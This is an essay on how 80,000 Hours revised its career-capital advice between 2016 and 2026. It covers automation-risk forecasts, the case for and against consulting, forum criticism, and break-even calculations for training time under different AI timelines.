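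Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many would actually disappear. *Behind the headline number*, a later review of their method, criticises the subjective labelling of whole occupations as automatable.

Since Frey and Osborne expected creativity and social intelligence to resist automation longest, Todd listed management, marketing, social work and engineering among the safest jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) had added that artists and academics were probably "safe for a while". The scores for particular occupations were less tidy:

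| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 1.2% |
| Marketing managers | 1.4% |
| Application developers | 4.2% |
| Management analysts, who include consultants | 13% |
| Economists | 43% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 61% |

Marketing managers' jobs were safe, but the specialist marketing jobs a beginner would be more likely to get were not. Economists scored 43%, even though Todd favoured economics for its flexibility. Tara's old profession was among the safest, so narrow career capital can still be secure.

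In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked the forecast against US employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and low-risk occupations did better than both. The high-risk average would also have fallen by about 6% without fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Telemarketers declined by 51%, as the forecast would suggest, but marketing specialists grew by 27%. The broad division between safer and riskier jobs therefore had some value, but the scores were a poor guide to individual occupations.

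The reasoning behind the safe list has held up worse, since work can no longer count as safe just because it is creative or social. Frey and Osborne used a subtle joke as an example of something a computer would struggle to produce. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human-written ones, and a 2025 study in which language models scored 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people.

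### Learning to program

A skill can be useful in many places without staying scarce, as programming shows. It was highly flexible in 2016 because almost every industry needed programmers. But AI can now write code for all those industries, so changing employer or sector offers little protection. Broady and colleagues report that most developers at Spotify now review AI-written code instead of writing their own. They also cite an estimate by Anthropic, an AI company, that nearly 75% of programming tasks can be automated.

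This had not caused a general loss of jobs by 2024. Employment in the occupations where AI was most applicable, including programming, sales and customer service, rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, and average wages rose by about 22%, not adjusted for inflation. These figures don't isolate programmers, and they end before the most capable coding systems appeared. Someone who followed Todd's advice in 2016 had years to benefit from it and move on to designing or managing software, but a beginner in 2026 can't expect the same return from a three-month coding course.

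The 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' chapter, *Which jobs best advance your career?*, lists standardised junior office jobs among the easiest for AI to replace. It still suggests a data science bootcamp as one way to gain a skill, if people can prove their competence and employers value it. It particularly recommends startups that apply existing AI to important problems, where people can learn to use the technology in practice.

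## How 80,000 Hours revised the advice, 2017–2026

80,000 Hours began to move away from recommending flexible career capital before the end of 2017. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists as a mistake that the guide had led some engaged readers to focus on consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship. 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best early jobs for people focused on its top problems, which included risks from AI and pandemics. It thought most of those readers should go straight into one of its "priority paths", the careers it was most excited about, or perhaps to graduate school.

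### The 2017 annual review

80,000 Hours gave three reasons. Specialist capital, which it called "narrow", was usually more useful than flexible capital to someone focused on a top problem. Many jobs with immediate impact also built good career capital. Some priority paths had a high and apparently rising discount rate on talent, meaning a suitable worker now was worth much more than the same worker a few years later.

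In its review for 2018, reproduced in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its talent survey, especially the answers about discount rates. It didn't think this changed its core advice.

80,000 Hours gave its 2017 entry the heading "People misunderstand our views on career capital", but admitted in it that it had "put too much emphasis on flexibility". It had also placed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a career ranking.

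The old and new advice were closer than this suggests. Todd had recommended consulting to people who didn't know what they wanted, and in the review 80,000 Hours still said it might suit someone very uncertain. 80,000 Hours changed its intended audience more than its advice. During 2017 it stopped giving workshops and assigned its advisers to one-to-one coaching for people who might enter a priority path. It recorded 50 large career changes that year, up from 19 in 2016. The people it coached had already chosen a problem, so they had less use for flexibility.

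But 80,000 Hours estimated that only 40% of them were already having an impact, compared with 72% the year before, because so many had gone to graduate school to become researchers.

### Criticism on the EA Forum

80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the guide's career capital chapter later that year, but did neither. In 2018 a forum user called lexande, a mathematics graduate working as a programmer at Google, pointed out that the guide recommended flexible capital while a section buried in an annual report recommended the opposite. The user thought 80,000 Hours should have corrected the guide if it had changed its mind, instead of blaming readers for misunderstanding it.

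The word "opposite" was too strong, since 80,000 Hours had preferred specialist capital only for people focused on its top problems. But a newcomer couldn't have known about the change. A staff member apologised and added a note to the top of the chapter. In its review for 2018, 80,000 Hours agreed with the criticism and said it should have added the note a year earlier. It had drafted two major articles on career capital, but Todd hadn't had time to get either ready to publish.

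The argument resumed in April 2019 in the comments on *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations* (Koehler 2019). Arden Koehler, who was about to join the staff, had written that most readers early in their careers would need considerable time to build "targeted" career capital. To lexande, this looked like another reversal. Koehler replied that 80,000 Hours still thought people should build capital with a specific plan in mind, and go directly into a path if they could.

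lexande's second objection, which was harder to answer, was that 80,000 Hours had changed its views so much in a few years that a student could hardly predict which specialist skills it would want in five or ten. Someone might spend years preparing for operations work at effective altruist organisations and then find the field full. lexande said that people who had made sacrifices to enter consulting or found a startup were already learning that 80,000 Hours now saw little value in what they had done.

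Someone in the thread replied that a crowded field is good news for the world, and that a person trained for AI policy in government could move to a think tank. That argument works if specialist capital carries over to neighbouring jobs, as it probably does in policy. It doesn't help the person who trained for operations, and lexande thought 80,000 Hours owed more to the individuals who had trusted it. Todd had argued for flexibility because the best options would probably change, and his own organisation's changes of mind were now evidence for his argument.

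### Alternatives to consulting

In 2019, Todd set out the new position in 80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths*. He wrote mainly for people who shared the organisation's longtermist priorities, which give great weight to effects on the far future. He still thought consulting was good career capital, but he estimated that someone who could get an offer from a top firm had at least a 65% chance of finding something better through a wider job search.

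Todd's alternatives included research at a think tank, work for a member of Congress, graduate study in economics or machine learning, and jobs at AI companies or promising startups. One person was choosing between consulting and a career as a magician that might include a national television show in India. Todd favored the career in magic because he thought media skills and connections would be rarer and more valuable than those of another consultant.

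Todd argued that consulting mainly keeps corporate options open, which matter less to people who don't plan to earn to give. Consulting lets them sample several industries, but usually not the work they might do in the long run, and its 60-hour weeks leave little time to investigate anything else.

The 65% was a guess. Todd also guessed that consulting was the best option about 10% of the time for people who could get such a job. Both figures can be right if up to a quarter of these people have a better option they wouldn't find.

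A graduate may also have to turn down a consulting job before knowing whether they will get a better one, because consultancies make offers around September and most other employers and graduate schools decide between December and February. Suppose the consulting job is worth 1, and a graduate who declines it has a 65% chance of a better job and a 35% chance of something worth 0.7. Declining is worthwhile only if the better job is worth at least 1.16 on average, since 0.65 × 1.16 + 0.35 × 0.7 is about 1. Todd suggested starting to test alternatives before the final year of university.

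He thought consulting remained more attractive for practical people heading into management or government, and for anyone who wanted to keep the option of earning to give. He also thought it made more sense in Europe, which had fewer good startup jobs, and for work on global health or factory farming. 80,000 Hours has kept its older career review, *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, online with a note that the review makes the case "sound stronger than it is for many people".

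### Consulting and a nonprofit job compared

In an appendix, Todd compared strategy consulting, which he considered the best of the prestigious corporate jobs, with work at a good nonprofit in a top problem area. He chose nonprofit work for the comparison because people often consider it the worst first step for career capital within the priority paths.

| | Strategy consulting | Good nonprofit |
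|---|---|---|
| Connections | Other consultants, corporate clients, a large alumni network | Experts, mentors and future collaborators on the same problem |
| Knowledge | Whatever the client does, such as IT systems at Japanese banks | The problem itself |
| Skills | Communication, problem solving, formal training | Managing people sooner, running a small organisation |
| Runway | High pay, though colleagues' spending habits reduce savings | Lower pay |
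| Credentials | Wide recognition as a sign of ability | More weight with employers in the same field |

Todd concluded that consulting was clearly better only for building financial runway. His comparison depends on finding an unusually good nonprofit, and he acknowledged that the average job in most of his alternative categories would usually be worse than an offer from one of the three leading consultancies. It also assumes the reader will stay in the field. A year of learning about AI policy is very useful if the next job is in AI policy, but someone who hasn't chosen a problem to work on can't know which knowledge or connections will be relevant.

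### What happened to people who took corporate jobs

Todd also looked at people 80,000 Hours had advised over the previous seven years. Several had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to roles that did good directly. In most cases they didn't seem to have gained more useful skills, or reached more senior positions, than people who had focused on impact the whole time. Some of the second group had raised millions of dollars for charity or founded new fields. Todd added that the corporate group wasn't clearly worse off either.

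Lewis Bollard spent a year at the consultancy Bain before working on animal welfare. He told 80,000 Hours that he had taken the job mainly as "a sort of a cop out" and had learned mostly about particular business sectors.

This is better evidence than the success stories in the guide, because Todd compared people who took different routes. But he gave no numbers, and the two groups may have differed in ability or interests from the start. He also left out people who went into the corporate world and never came back, which makes the corporate route look better for the world than it was.

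### Why Todd changed his mind

Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had erred by promoting the memorable idea that consulting could do more good than working at a nonprofit. It had not realised how hard the idea would be to correct, and had struggled to correct it from 2015 onwards.

Todd also listed changes in the organisation's views. Its priority paths had shifted towards policy and research, for which corporate jobs were not the best preparation, and it had become less keen on earning to give. It was more confident about which problems were most pressing. It had seen how more careers developed, and had concluded that people learn most by testing the paths that might be best in the long run. He had also come to think that specialisation is more useful for people who work as part of a community.

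Most of these reasons concern which jobs do the most good, and only the observed careers are direct evidence of how well corporate jobs train people. Someone who disagrees with 80,000 Hours about which problems are most pressing therefore has less reason to follow the revision. The argument about community also works better for the group than for each member. If a hundred people specialise in different things, some of them will have the skills that turn out to matter, but the others will still be worse off for having guessed wrong, as lexande had complained.

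### Ngo's case for general advantages

On 21 March 2019 Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, instead of doing good directly or working at the movement's own organisations. He was answering a different 80,000 Hours post saying that the movement was short of people with specific skills. He worried that readers would pursue skills and neglect networks and credentials, whose benefits are easy to underrate because they are hard to argue for explicitly. He was excited about CSET, a research centre on technology policy, largely because its leaders had excellent networks and credentials and understood American politics.

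Ngo and Todd disagreed about how far experience transfers. Ngo thought that leading one team prepares a person to lead most others. Todd thought consultants learned to improve the systems of large companies, but his priority areas needed people who could set up systems at small ones. They also valued connections differently. Ngo expected each new contact within effective altruism to be worth less once a person knew enough people there, while contacts outside it would be new to the whole movement. Todd accepted that outsiders were useful but thought it very important to meet people with relevant expertise and shared aims.

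Neither had systematic data, and Ngo said his main assumptions were unproven. He guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become useful on balance, and that outside experience might make someone more than ten times as valuable in a later job. He was very uncertain about the second guess. It matters more than the first because a gain close to tenfold would justify a decade of preparation in an ordinary career. He also conceded that credentials are often overrated and that many people keep accumulating career capital without ever using it.

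### A new rule in 2023 and a new worry in 2024

In September 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new edition of the guide, with the rule "get good at something useful". It said that a focus on transferable career capital, its later term for flexible capital, might lead people to neglect experience, such as working in an AI lab or studying synthetic biology, that they would need for the most impactful jobs. The guide advised readers to choose a valuable skill that suited them, find somewhere to practise it, and make concrete back-up plans instead of relying on "general 'transferability'".

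Further down, in the chapter itself, 80,000 Hours kept its old rule that people should favour transferable capital when they were young or unsure, other things being equal. It added that other things often aren't equal, because the most impactful jobs often require specialist capital. Consulting, finance and law stayed on a list of options people commonly consider.

Asking for a specific back-up plan is an improvement, because a skill that is useful in many other jobs is little use to someone who wouldn't want any of them. But the plan has to be realistic. lexande had complained that 80,000 Hours' examples of a last resort included moving back in with parents and returning to a summer job at a deli, and noted that the deli might not be hiring.

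By February 2024, 80,000 Hours was worried about the reverse of its 2017 problem, writing in *Our new series on building skills* that many readers were "underappreciating the importance of career capital" and trying to have an impact right away. It argued that a few jobs do far more good than the rest and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them, so neglecting it could mean giving up a lot of impact later for a small gain now.

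80,000 Hours gave no figures for how many readers had made either mistake. Its own corrections may have contributed to the swing. It had observed how easily people overcorrect in response to a correction, though it was explaining a different problem, the impression that it cared only about AI.

### The three mistakes of the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, keeps only one of Todd's two original warnings, the one about neglecting career capital, and still uses Kate as the example. It adds warnings about failing to find out what will advance you most efficiently and about waiting too long to have an impact.

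80,000 Hours advises readers to look for an efficient route by asking people a few steps ahead of them what would help most over the next year. Daniel Ziegler could program and wanted to do AI safety research. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, for advice. He then studied reinforcement learning full-time with a housemate for six weeks and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. After eight years as a nurse, Rashida Polk entered technology policy through a fellowship, without taking another degree. Like the stories in the 2016–2017 guide, these examples show that a route exists but not how often it works.

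80,000 Hours still has some concern about inflexible capital. Lauren Kuhns finished a psychology PhD she didn't enjoy and found it wasn't especially helpful for the jobs she wanted. Todd could have used her story in 2016 as a warning about narrow capital, but 80,000 Hours now treats it as a failure to check what a particular job requires. It tells people without a specific career goal to go wherever they will learn fastest.

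80,000 Hours has changed its view of brand-name employers more. Todd once recommended consulting, professional services and Teach First. 80,000 Hours now lists all three, along with finance and law, among the prestigious options that people get "sucked into", and says such options are often "an expensive form of procrastination". Its test is to imagine that you could never tell anyone you had done the job. If you would no longer want it, you are probably after the prestige.

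Todd had also warned in 2016 that people overrate brand names, but 80,000 Hours now puts the burden of proof on taking a prestigious job first. It compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at Deloitte followed by a move to a nonprofit. The detour makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit job. Otherwise the person has lost two years of impact.

### When a year of training pays off

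To decide whether a detour is worthwhile, 80,000 Hours tells readers to consider their time horizon (how long they will be able to use what they learn) and how much more career capital the detour would give them than having an impact straight away. In its example, a person with a five-year horizon can spend the first year on training that makes them 30% more productive. They would produce nothing that year but 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work over the next four, slightly more than the 5 they would produce without training.

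The same reasoning gives a general rule. With a horizon of T years and a gain of g, a year of training pays off if (T − 1)(1 + g) is greater than T, which means g must exceed 1/(T − 1). For a five-year horizon the break-even gain is 25%, and for a 40-year career it is about 2.6%. If the training takes d years, the break-even gain is d/(T − d):

| Time horizon | One year of training | Two years | Five years |
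|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 67% | Never pays off |
| 10 years | 11% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 years | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 40 years | 2.6% | 5% | 14% |

The gain has to be measured against what the person would have learned at work anyway. According to American figures that 80,000 Hours cites, earnings grow by about 3.3% a year between the ages of 25 and 34, so a course that raised productivity by 3% might add nothing.

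80,000 Hours supports its example by noting that college graduates earn around 50% more than high school graduates. But college takes four years, so it would have to raise output by 400% over a five-year horizon. The example works better for a student with one year left. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that the final year alone raises earnings by roughly 30%, just above the 25% threshold. Caplan attributes much of this gain to employers rewarding the degree itself, so output could rise by less.

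### AI and the time horizon

Expectations about AI affect the advice because they can shorten the planning horizon of someone who has decades left to work. 80,000 Hours reasons that a decade of preparation could easily be justified if the world stays relatively normal, because opportunities in global health and climate change are disappearing slowly. If AI is going to change everything within five years and create opportunities that never return, people need a much larger gain from preparation to justify the delay.

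Few people can be sure which of these futures to expect, and 80,000 Hours suggests averaging over scenarios. If someone gives equal odds to horizons of five and 40 years, the average is 22.5 years, and the break-even gain for a year of training is 4.7%, much nearer the long-horizon figure. If each year of work in the short scenario is worth ten times as much as one in the long scenario, a year of training forgoes 5.5 units of impact on average (half of 10 plus half of 1). The later work it improves is worth 39.5 units, so the break-even gain rises to about 14%.

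Whether to train first also depends on when the most important years will come. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when truly advanced systems are deployed or key treaties are signed. If nearly all of a person's impact will fall in the fifth year, they lose almost none of it by training for a year, as long as they finish in time. Movement builders lose more by waiting, because the people they persuade early can go on to persuade others.

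This is hard to reconcile with what 80,000 Hours wrote in February 2024, that whether to do a machine learning PhD "doesn't depend (much) on your AI timelines". Suppose the PhD takes five years and the student does nothing else useful in that time. If it raises their later output by 30%, it pays off only with a horizon of about 22 years or more. If it doubles their output, which the 2023 edition considered possible for someone who becomes an AI safety researcher instead of an engineer, the horizon must be at least ten years. If it makes them ten times as productive, 5.6 years is enough.

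The 2024 claim therefore requires very large gains, which 80,000 Hours did expect from career capital in some cases. It is also easier to defend for students whose research is useful in itself. If they do half as much good during the PhD as they would have done in a job, doubling their later impact makes up for the loss after 7.5 years instead of ten.
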